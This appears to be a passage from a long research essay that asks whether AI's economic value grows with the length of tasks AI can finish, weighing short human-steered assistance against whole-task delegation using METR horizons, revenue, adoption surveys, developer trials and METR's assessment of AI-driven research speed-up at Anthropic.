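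Thomas Kwa of METR replied that he expected more realistic tasks to be harder by a constant factor, but AI performance on them to improve at similar rates. If the factor were ten, a seven-month doubling time would make up the difference in about two years. The illustrative calculation from OpenAI's figures gave an 80% horizon of 17 minutes on its researchers' requests in October 2026, so models may have only just become able to do ten-minute jobs at that reliability. Models can lack context even when they have the files. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed.

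Ho also called it absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could do everything because any job is a series of seconds. He argued that each cut creates more context to pass on and makes it harder to tell which piece caused a failure. With short assistance, the user has to pass on that context, trace failures and join the pieces, and the time this takes determines whether splitting a job is worthwhile.

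### A worked example

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours. The person can split it into sixteen half-hour pieces, spend 5 minutes per piece instructing the AI and checking the result, and redo the 10% of pieces that fail. Or the person can hand over the whole job, spend 40 minutes on instructions and checking, and do all of it by hand if the AI fails.

| Way of working | Instructing and checking | Redoing failures | Person's time |
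|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen pieces, 5 minutes each | 80 min | 48 min | 128 min |
| Whole job, 50% success | 40 min | 240 min | 280 min |
| Whole job, 90% success | 40 min | 48 min | 88 min |
| Sixteen pieces, 15 minutes each | 240 min | 48 min | 288 min |

If the job takes *T* minutes by hand, short assistance costs *S* minutes of instructing and checking and a fraction *f* of the pieces fail, the person spends *S* + *fT* minutes. With whole-task delegation the cost is *D* + (1 − *p*)*T*, where *D* is the time for instructions and checking and *p* is the chance of success. The two costs are equal when

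*p* = 1 − *f* − (*S* − *D*)/*T*

If checking each piece takes 5 minutes, delegation breaks even when the AI succeeds on about 82% of whole jobs. If checking takes 15 minutes, the break-even rate falls to about 48%. Ten extra minutes of checking per piece therefore favor delegation as much as raising the AI's success rate on whole jobs by about 33 percentage points.

The example fixes the failure rate on the pieces at 10%, but a better model also does better on the pieces. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5, which is only a rough guide here, the odds of success fall by a factor of about five between half-hour and eight-hour tasks. With 5-minute checks, delegating the whole job saves more time once its success rate is within 8.3 percentage points of the rate on the pieces, because the 40 minutes saved in checking are 8.3% of 480. If models improve without changing the slope of this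 curve, they reach that point at about 98% success on the pieces and 89% on the whole job, which implies a 50% horizon of almost 300 hours. With the steeper slope that METR found for most earlier models, the implied horizon is about 110 hours.

METR's highest published horizon is at least 16 hours. Reaching 300 hours would take about four more doublings, or roughly fifteen months at the pace METR reported in November 2026. This calculation assumes that a piece of a real job is no harder than a test task of the same length. But with 15-minute checks, delegation would beat short assistance at every level of ability on Opus 4.5's curve. Longer horizons therefore favour delegation much more strongly where checking pieces is slow.

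GDPval supplies real figures for a similar calculation. In the method Patwardhan and colleagues call "try 1 time, then fix it", a professional asks a model for the finished product, reviews it, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. On average the tasks took 404 minutes by hand and a review took 109. GPT-5's work won 39% of the comparisons with a professional's, so the expected time was 360 minutes (109 for the review, 246 for redoing failures and about 5 for the model), which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, and using it made the professional slower.

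The 109-minute review is 27% of the time the job takes. At that proportion, reviewing the example's eight-hour job would take 130 minutes. That is more than the total time a person spends with short assistance, so delegation would lose even at 100% success. The 130-minute estimate is probably too high, because the graders had never seen the task before and were comparing two or more products, and someone who set the task would review it faster. But the example's 5 minutes for checking a half-hour piece may be too low, since 27% of half an hour is about 8 minutes. If checking took 27% of the job either way, delegation would need a 90% success rate.

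### What breaks the assumptions

The example assumes that the pieces are independent. If each failed piece also spoils the next one, the person has to redo 20% of the work instead of 10%, and the break-even point drops from 82% to about 72%. Some jobs can hardly be split. An engineer looking for the cause of an intermittent fault may not know the second step until the first has produced an answer, and most of the effort goes into deciding what to try.

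A failed whole job may also be partly usable. If the person can repair it in two hours instead of starting again, delegation is the better choice at any success rate above 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic.

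Repeated attempts would help delegation too, but only if they fail for different reasons. If they did, a person who kept trying at 50% success and 40 minutes per attempt would spend 80 minutes on average, well below the 128 for short assistance. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's runs suggests that this is too optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again. Patwardhan and colleagues also assume independence in their estimates for repeated attempts, which put GPT-5 at 1.39 times the speed of a professional working alone.

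The person in the example also notices every error, but suppose they miss one failure in ten. With sixteen pieces and a 10% failure rate, about 15% of finished jobs would contain at least one bad piece. If the person handed over whole jobs and 82% succeeded, fewer than 2% of all jobs would be failures the person missed. A bad piece usually does less damage than a failed job, and someone skimming eight hours of work would probably miss more than one failure in ten. Still, checking more often does not make the result safer if people check carelessly, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they approved a dangerous command. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of disasters out of their estimates, though the experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic.

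It also matters how a person's attention is spread over the day, because sixteen interruptions leave little time for anything else, while one handover and one review leave hours free. If the person needs another 5 minutes to get back into the job each time, short assistance takes 208 minutes and the break-even point falls to 65%. This matters most to people who run many agents at once, like OpenAI's researchers, because their attention limits how much they can get done. Cutting the job into very small pieces is also inefficient, since 48 ten-minute pieces at 5 minutes each would take 240 minutes of the person's time before they had redone any of them.

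### Do people in the loop lengthen the tasks AI can finish?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, offers the most direct comparison. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chat conversations and a million records of API use from November 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. In both settings, success rates fell as tasks got longer, but they fell much more slowly in chat.

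| Setting | Task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time |
|---|---|
| METR's tests | about 2 hours |
| API use, mostly by businesses | about 3.5 hours |
| Chat | about 19 hours |

Anthropic gave two explanations for the longer times. Users can divide a complex task into steps and correct Claude between them, and they tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to manage. METR gives every model the same tasks, which removes the effect of users choosing them.

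The API figure helps separate the effect of people steering the work from other explanations. Anthropic (2026), in the full report, describes API use as mostly automated, with little back-and-forth, yet the API's 50% point was 1.75 times METR's. Selection, or generous marking by Claude, probably explains most of that difference. Steering is more likely to explain the further gap between the API and chat, a factor of more than five. That factor is an upper limit on the effect of steering, because API tasks are typically more challenging.

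The 19-hour figure also comes from a straight line fitted to averages for each kind of task. When success declines slowly with task length, the line reaches 50% only at long tasks, and a small error in its slope changes that length a lot. The comparison is therefore good evidence that human involvement extends what an AI can finish, but poor evidence of how much. It also leaves out the people's own time. Someone who steers Claude through a 19-hour task may spend one hour or ten, and in the worked example that difference decides which way of working is cheaper.

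Anthropic's productivity estimates suggest that failures reduce the gains from automated work slightly more than those from chat. It calculated that widespread use of AI could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year. Allowing for Claude's failures lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for chat tasks and 1.0 for API tasks.

People have not moved steadily towards delegation in chat. In August, they worked with Claude by refining a result, learning or getting feedback in 47% of conversations, and left the task to it in 49%. In November, the shares were 52% and 45%, so Anthropic attributed the earlier rise in delegation partly to a temporary spike. One reason may be that people move the tasks that are easiest to delegate out of chat. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding continued to move from collaborative chat to automated use of the API.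 The occupations behind the tasks in the two settings pay about the same, with average hourly wages in February 2026 of $47.90 for chat and $50.70 for the API, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

### The case that AI's advantage lies in short-horizon work

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They wrote when GPT-3 was still the leading example of a language model, and they were arguing against the scenario in which people lose control of AI. They say this scenario requires AIs with long-term goals to be so much more useful than other AIs that anyone without them would fall far behind. The proper comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AIs with short-term goals.

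They define short-term work broadly, as any work that people can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy until it has played out. They explicitly count systems that drive cars or trade shares as short-term, and these are agents rather than tools. An AI that completes a 16-hour programming job and passes its tests is therefore also a short-term system. METR's trend so far does not contradict their argument, but the argument does not show that short assistance is better than handing over whole tasks.

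Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable over long periods. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead, but the advantage fades as forecasts reach further ahead. They expect the same in business and politics, with AI having a "sweet spot" at moderate time horizons and little advantage beyond it. They illustrate this with two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. The AI executive's plan might be like a chess sacrifice that only a vast tree of possible replies can justify, and the board would have to trust it blindly. They doubt that such plans succeed outside games.

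Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running a company, firms that pay so well would have hired cleverer people.

Another argument concerns training. A system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions will rarely receive a useful signal if any action may lead to a dead end. With a 10% risk at each step, for example, only about one run in 200 would survive 50 steps. Those who make this argument therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason why such training should consistently produce long-term goals.

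The growth in horizons since then weakens the training argument. Reinforcement learning, which they said had seen little success outside games and simple settings, has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. But they attributed its success in chess to the limited choice of moves and the chance to return to an earlier position and try again. Programming tasks with automatic scores share some of these features, while running a company does not. The sweet spot extends further than a sceptic in 2022 might have guessed, and the data do not yet show where it ends.

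Readers of the essay objected that engineers and scientists also need long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. A good software engineer designs a program with years of changes in mind. If they are right, people cannot judge some engineering work on its own merits when it is finished, and short-term AI would cover less than Barak and Edelman suppose. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one field where elaborate strategy pays off. That matters for the danger of losing control of AI, but much less for where most of the economic value lies.

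A stronger objection is that finishing a long project depends only partly on forecasting. Soares pointed out that long tasks run into obstacles nobody predicted, and an agent that responds well to each one can succeed without seeing far ahead. Weather forecasts give no evidence about the limits of that ability. A system might also get well ahead of a person over a year by making thousands of small decisions, each slightly quicker or better informed than the person's.

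Branwen's argument for replacing human strategists with AI requires only that the AI be about as good and much faster or cheaper, since a human executive who approves every major decision also takes time. Barak and Edelman would reply that strategic decisions are few. If a chief executive spends a day on a choice that takes AI engineers a month to carry out, that adds about 5% to the total time, and the firm may accept this delay to have someone it can hold responsible.

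## How to test whether economic value follows horizons

If longer horizons make AI more useful, customers should pay more for it, more firms should use it, and people using newer models should get more done. Company sales, business surveys and experiments with workers can test these predictions. Their results so far differ widely, because each measures a different part of AI's value.

### A ratio of growth rates

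Dollars and percentages of firms can go on the same scale if each is compared with the growth of horizons over the same period. Suppose value *V* rises as the horizon *H* raised to some power *k*. Figures from two dates then give

*k* = ln(*V*₂ / *V*₁) / ln(*H*₂ / *H*₁)

If *k* is 1, doubling the horizon doubles value. If *k* is 0.2, doubling the horizon adds about 15% to value, and if *k* is 1.3, it multiplies value by about 2.5. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't change *k*, so most of the doubts about METR's human times matter little here.

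The ratio compares two trends and cannot show that one caused the other. Anything else that grew exponentially in the same years, such as the electricity that AI data centres use, would also give a fairly steady *k*.

### Revenue

AI companies usually publish an annualised run rate, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose about ninefold during 2025. The longest 50% horizon among its models on METR's current suite rose 5.3-fold, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The natural logarithms of these increases are 2.20 and 1.67, so their ratio, *k*, is about 1.3.

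Small changes in the inputs can move *k* to either side of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February, so Anthropic began the year with an older and probably weaker model. If that model's horizon was 30 minutes, *k* falls to 0.93. METR's correction of March 2026 may have lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by as much as 20%, which would raise *k* to 1.5. Run rates are also unaudited, and one strong month can inflate them. Anthropic planned to go public in November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). More reliable figures may follow, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

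One company's sales depend on its rivals as well as its models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Yet OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had twice the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If buyers chose companies based only on horizon, OpenAI should have done better that year. But a smaller company can grow faster from its lower base, and many of OpenAI's customers are individuals who pay a fixed monthly price for ChatGPT regardless of how long a task it can finish.

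Adding the companies together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Todd's total for the leading companies, which excludes Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. METR estimated in January that horizons for models since 2023 double every 131 days, or grow 6.9-fold a year, which gives a *k* of 0.6 for 2024 and 0.8 for 2025. METR's newer estimate of tenfold growth a year gives 0.9 for 2026.

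The rise in *k* may only reflect a shift in revenue toward faster-growing companies. If OpenAI's revenue is four times Anthropic's, and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its usual pace once it accounts for most of the revenue.

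Revenue is also an imperfect measure of value. Businesses that build on a model generally pay for the amount of text it processes, so an hour of an agent's work costs more than a chat reply, even if the agent fails. Longer tasks can therefore raise revenue without raising the benefit per dollar. Todd points out that revenue may also understate value, because fierce competition from open-source models probably holds prices below what the work is worth. He also notes that more revenue pays for more computing power, which AI companies use to train better models. Some of the correlation between revenue and horizons therefore exists because revenue helps lengthen horizons.

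### Adoption

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% over about eight months, while the longest horizon METR had measured at least tripled, from 320 minutes to 16 hours or more. The logarithms of these growth factors are 0.20 and at least 1.10, so *k* is at most about 0.2. The share cannot exceed 100%, but that limit hardly slows its growth at 22%. Replacing the share with the odds (firms that use AI divided by firms that do not) raises this bound only to 0.23.

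In its 2026 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June and weighted them by each country's contribution to world output (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder*). McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. In mid-2025 o3's horizon of 121 minutes was close to the longest available, and a year later the longest was at least about eight times that, so *k* is again at most 0.2.

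McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, which makes *k* zero. But the share does not reflect the size of the effect, so a company whose gain had tripled would count the same in both years.

Firms can also change what they buy without changing whether they use AI. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Malo and colleagues looked for this effect in market data and found mixed evidence. Purchased software's share of US investment rose, and installations of the commercial programs they tracked grew.

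Malo and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap. A firm that builds its own software pays to write, test and maintain it, to move its data across, and to cover the cost of failures. Agents clearly make the writing cheaper, but nobody has measured whether they lower the other costs as much. They also point out that demand can collapse once people have an alternative. New questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow fell from about 207,000 a month at its peak in 2014 to 986 in September 2026, though the decline began years before ChatGPT.

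### Why the ratios differ

| Measure | Growth in value | Growth in longest horizon | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, 2025 | 9-fold | 5.3-fold (Anthropic's own models) | 1.3 |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, 2025 | 4.7-fold | 6.9-fold | 0.8 |
| Large companies scaling up agents, 2025 to 2026 | 27% to 40% | about 8-fold or more | at most 0.2 |
| US firms using AI, over about eight months | 18% to 22% | 3-fold or more | at most 0.2 |
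| Companies reporting an effect on profit, 2025 to 2026 | 37% both years | about 8-fold or more | 0 |

The main reason for the spread is that revenue grows when existing customers spend more, while an adoption survey counts each firm only once. If the number of customers grew by 22% and revenue grew ninefold, the average customer would be spending 7.4 times as much. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's use of agents, valued at list prices, quadrupled between mid-August and October, but a survey of whether firms use AI would have recorded no change there.

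Another reason is that METR measures horizons mostly on programming. A software company may buy far more from Anthropic once an agent can finish a day's programming, while a restaurant or a building firm has little use for that ability. The Census Bureau counts all these firms, so a small group of heavy users could produce most of the growth in revenue while the share of firms using AI barely moves.

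Slow adoption seems to explain only part of why *k* is lower for adoption than for revenue. If every firm takes a year to respond to a longer horizon and horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, the delay leaves *k* unchanged, because horizons grew by the same factor last year as this year. Delay lowers *k* if horizon growth has sped up recently, as METR's data suggest. But a change from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6 months would only halve *k*. Correcting for it would raise the adoption figure to about 0.4, still well below the figures for revenue.

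### Trials with programmers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide at random who may use AI, so differences in results come from the AI. Early experiments tested brief AI assistance. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) studied 96 Google engineers doing a complex task typical of work there. Those who could use three AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more hours a day programming gained more.

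*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received an assistant that suggested the next piece of code. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Code completion is a tool in the sense of the 2012 debate, since the programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion. It produced these gains when the best models' horizons were still only minutes long.

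METR's early-2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025), gave the opposite result. Its participants were the 16 developers whose issues Tadepalli counted. Their tasks averaged two hours, and they defined each one before learning whether they could use AI on it. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

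The best horizon at the time was between one and two hours of contractors' time, which helps explain the result. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software, so one hour of a contractor's time corresponds to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's. The developers in the trial were maintainers or close to it, and their tasks were 10 to 40 times as long as those 3 to 12 minutes.

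METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original study and 47 new ones had done more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. If the central estimates for the original developers are right, AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of 1.45 between the trials (1.19 divided by 0.82). The best horizon grew by a factor of about two to five, which puts *k* somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

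METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three and does not speed up the rest, it saves 15% of the total time. If the developer leaves out those three tasks, the study will measure no saving.

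The tasks that remained in the trial show some of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on the tasks that developers had expected to be much shorter with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

Parallel work is harder to deal with. Developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. A trial that times one person on one task works for short assistance, where the person is present throughout, but works poorly for whole-task delegation, because much of the benefit is what the person does in the meantime. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

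### A trial across model generations

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people gain more from better models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that averaged about 26 minutes. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

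Access to any model raised earnings per minute, including the bonus, from $0.73 to $1.79. Each additional year of model progress cut task time by about a further 8%. People therefore became 8.7% faster per year while horizons grew 6.9-fold, so *k* is about 0.04 and a doubling of the horizon makes people about 3% faster. The comparison somewhat understates the value of longer horizons, because the ability to finish a five-hour job makes little difference on a task that takes less than half an hour.

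Merali also separated analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, from agentic tasks, which required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

| | Analytical tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in earnings per minute, with bonus | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Gain in grade, on a seven-point scale | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Fall in task time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% |

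None of the figures for agentic tasks differs reliably from zero. But this does not show that agents are worth less than tools, because participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to other software and had to carry out the steps it proposed themselves. Merali's experiment therefore resembles only the half of the test for the capability claim in which a model advises. Advice helped a lot with analysis and much less with work spread over several programs. Measuring how much autonomy would add would require a third group with an agent that could operate the programs itself.

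Merali's results on quality are less favourable to having people check AI's work. He had models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graders scored their answers. A tenfold increase in training compute added about half a point to a model's grade, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether their model was weak or strong. Their answers with AI therefore scored higher than those the weak models produced alone, but lower than those of the strongest models.

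Branwen had made the same point about chess players and their engines. Participants in Merali's study also lost money, since an answer from the best models, submitted unchanged, would probably have earned the bonus. The averages do not show why. Participants may have spoiled good drafts, as Merali believes, or they may have asked the model for the wrong thing and received worse drafts than the researcher did. Better instructions would solve the second problem without taking the person out of the work.

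### From code to finished software

Saving time on a task has little value if it does not lead to a product that someone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI tool use. It matched developers who took up a tool with similar developers and compared their activity before and after. The number of commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

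These effects are cumulative, so dividing each by the one before it gives the gain from each generation of tools. Interactive agents raised commits by 71% over autocomplete (2.4 divided by 1.4), and autonomous agents raised them by another 17% (2.8 divided by 2.4). Most of the increase therefore came from tools that worked alongside the programmer. But autonomous agents are newer, and their users may not yet have learned to use them well.

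Releases, the finished versions that reach users, rose far less. Quartz (2026) reports a 20% increase, while a summary from MIT Sloan reports 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, meaning later steps that still depend on people, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. At that elasticity, if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, teams raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%.

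A standard formula from economics shows what this implies. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on the AI's work *A* and human effort *E*, output is

(½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *E*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, and *E* stays the same, output rises by 24%, close to the measured growth in releases. Even if *A* rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights for illustration. If human effort had a weight of only a quarter, the maximum increase would be 59%. In either case, using AI to write more code soon adds little to output unless people do more of the other work or AI takes over some of it.

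This result is compatible with both sides of the debate over tools and agents. Supporters of tools can read it as evidence that the human part of the work is essential and that AI is worth most as a complement to it. Under Branwen's version of Amdahl's law, the same bottleneck is a reason to remove the person. Choosing between these views requires evidence on whether an AI could supply the same judgment, and the data show only that human effort limits output.

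Writing code faster may also create more work later. Malo and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026. In one, He and colleagues found that an initial gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. In the other, Song and colleagues found that open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more coordination.

Not everyone agrees that large increases in code mean so little. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The weakest point is his assumption that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR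 colleagues disagree with his conclusion. However, the calculation above holds human effort fixed, whereas a researcher who no longer writes code can spend those hours on something else. If coding had taken half the working day, this alone could double the time spent on other work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

One test is AI development itself, where software skills matter a great deal and companies have strong reasons to use their own models. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Its researchers did not try the unreleased models themselves.

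METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This is a change in the rate of progress, so it has no *k* to compare with the others. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

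METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. It suspects that other causes mattered substantially in late 2025, so its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the increase applies to October 2026. If the pace rose by 90% and AI supplied 80% of that rise, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR's 80% is a subjective estimate, and people at Anthropic disagree about the share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI.

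In informal Slack polls, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as loose evidence, but a large personal gain can be real even when the overall gain is modest, because some steps, such as waiting weeks for a training run, may not get faster. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole would go twice as fast.

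The doubling also did not require AI to work independently on the most important research. METR wrote that AI could not yet contribute to the key stages of training in a way that was both "highly significant and fully autonomous". Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, though they described early "signs of life" of autonomous contributions. This assistance included agents that can work for hours under staff direction. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can gain a great deal from AI while they stay in charge of the research, but it does not show that they could have gained as much from systems that only advise.

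METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too low or too high. The true acceleration may be larger if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if the index has understated gains in real-world work. It may be smaller if Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, or if the gains are limited to tasks whose results are easy to verify. The index consists largely of such tasks, so this last doubt also applies to METR's horizons.

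Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

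In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Its private statement was less cautious. Brinsa reports that the central private estimate was just below two, that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that, within weeks, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

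## How to judge whether the trend shows coupling

AI task horizons have grown exponentially, and AI companies' revenue and the use of agents have grown quickly too. Coupling is the stronger claim that usefulness and autonomy rise together because one requires the other. The same trend would appear if both rose over time for unrelated reasons, if companies used their revenue to lengthen horizons, or if companies preferred to build agents.

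### Why two rising lines prove little

Any two quantities that grow exponentially correlate almost perfectly over time, even if neither affects the other. In the invented figures below, an AI's task horizon and a company's revenue each double in some years and quadruple in others.

| Year | Horizon (minutes) | Growth | Revenue ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 8 | 2-fold | 4 | 4-fold |
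| 3 | 32 | 4-fold | 8 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 64 | 2-fold | 32 | 4-fold |
| 5 | 256 | 4-fold | 64 | 2-fold |
| 6 | 512 | 2-fold | 256 | 4-fold |

The correlation between the logarithms of horizon and revenue is 0.98, and their lines would look nearly parallel on a logarithmic chart. But revenue grew fastest in the years when the horizon grew slowest, so the correlation between their yearly growth rates is −1. A test for coupling should therefore compare changes instead of levels. If longer horizons bring in revenue, an unusually large jump in horizons should come before or alongside an unusually large jump in revenue.

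Horizon measurements are too imprecise to give a good estimate of how much horizons affect revenue. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard error is about half a doubling, and the difference between two independently measured horizons has a standard error of about 0.72 doublings. If true yearly growth has a standard deviation of about half a doubling, only about a third of the variance in measured growth would be real, and horizons would appear to affect revenue about a third as much as they really do.

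Part of the error cancels because METR runs all its models on the same tasks. Error from the choice of curve cancels less easily because that choice matters most for recent models. METR reports that reasonable alternatives lower these models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A weak correlation between changes would therefore be little evidence against coupling.

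Comparing different kinds of work over the same period would be more informative. Horizons differ between fields, so researchers could check whether spending on AI grew fastest where horizons grew fastest. Growth common to every field could not produce that pattern.

### When revenue pays for longer horizons

Even a correlation between changes would leave open which causes which, because revenue pays for the computing power that companies use to train better models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how closely horizons should follow compute. They assume that a model's horizon *Y* depends on its training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms *A*, so that *Y* = *F*(*AC*). Algorithms improve as researchers spend compute *E* on experiments, at a rate that may slow as ideas get harder to find:

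d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

In the model, if horizons and compute both grow at steady rates, those rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. For OpenAI, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same exponential rate between 2018 and 2025.

That chart has the same weakness as the invented figures, because both lines rise over time. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same algorithms at every size. The passage of time cannot explain a pattern within either family. One shared slope for horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. They did not consider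 this decisive, because they had only two families and the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

Even if causation ran entirely from revenue to horizons, it could produce the ratio of growth rates seen in 2025. As an illustration, suppose that longer horizons brought in no money, that AI companies spent a fixed share of their revenue on compute, and that a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The leading companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so their compute would have grown 6.6-fold. If horizons kept pace with compute, the ratio of revenue's growth rate to that of horizons would be ln 4.7 / ln 6.6, or 0.8, the same as in the real data for 2025.

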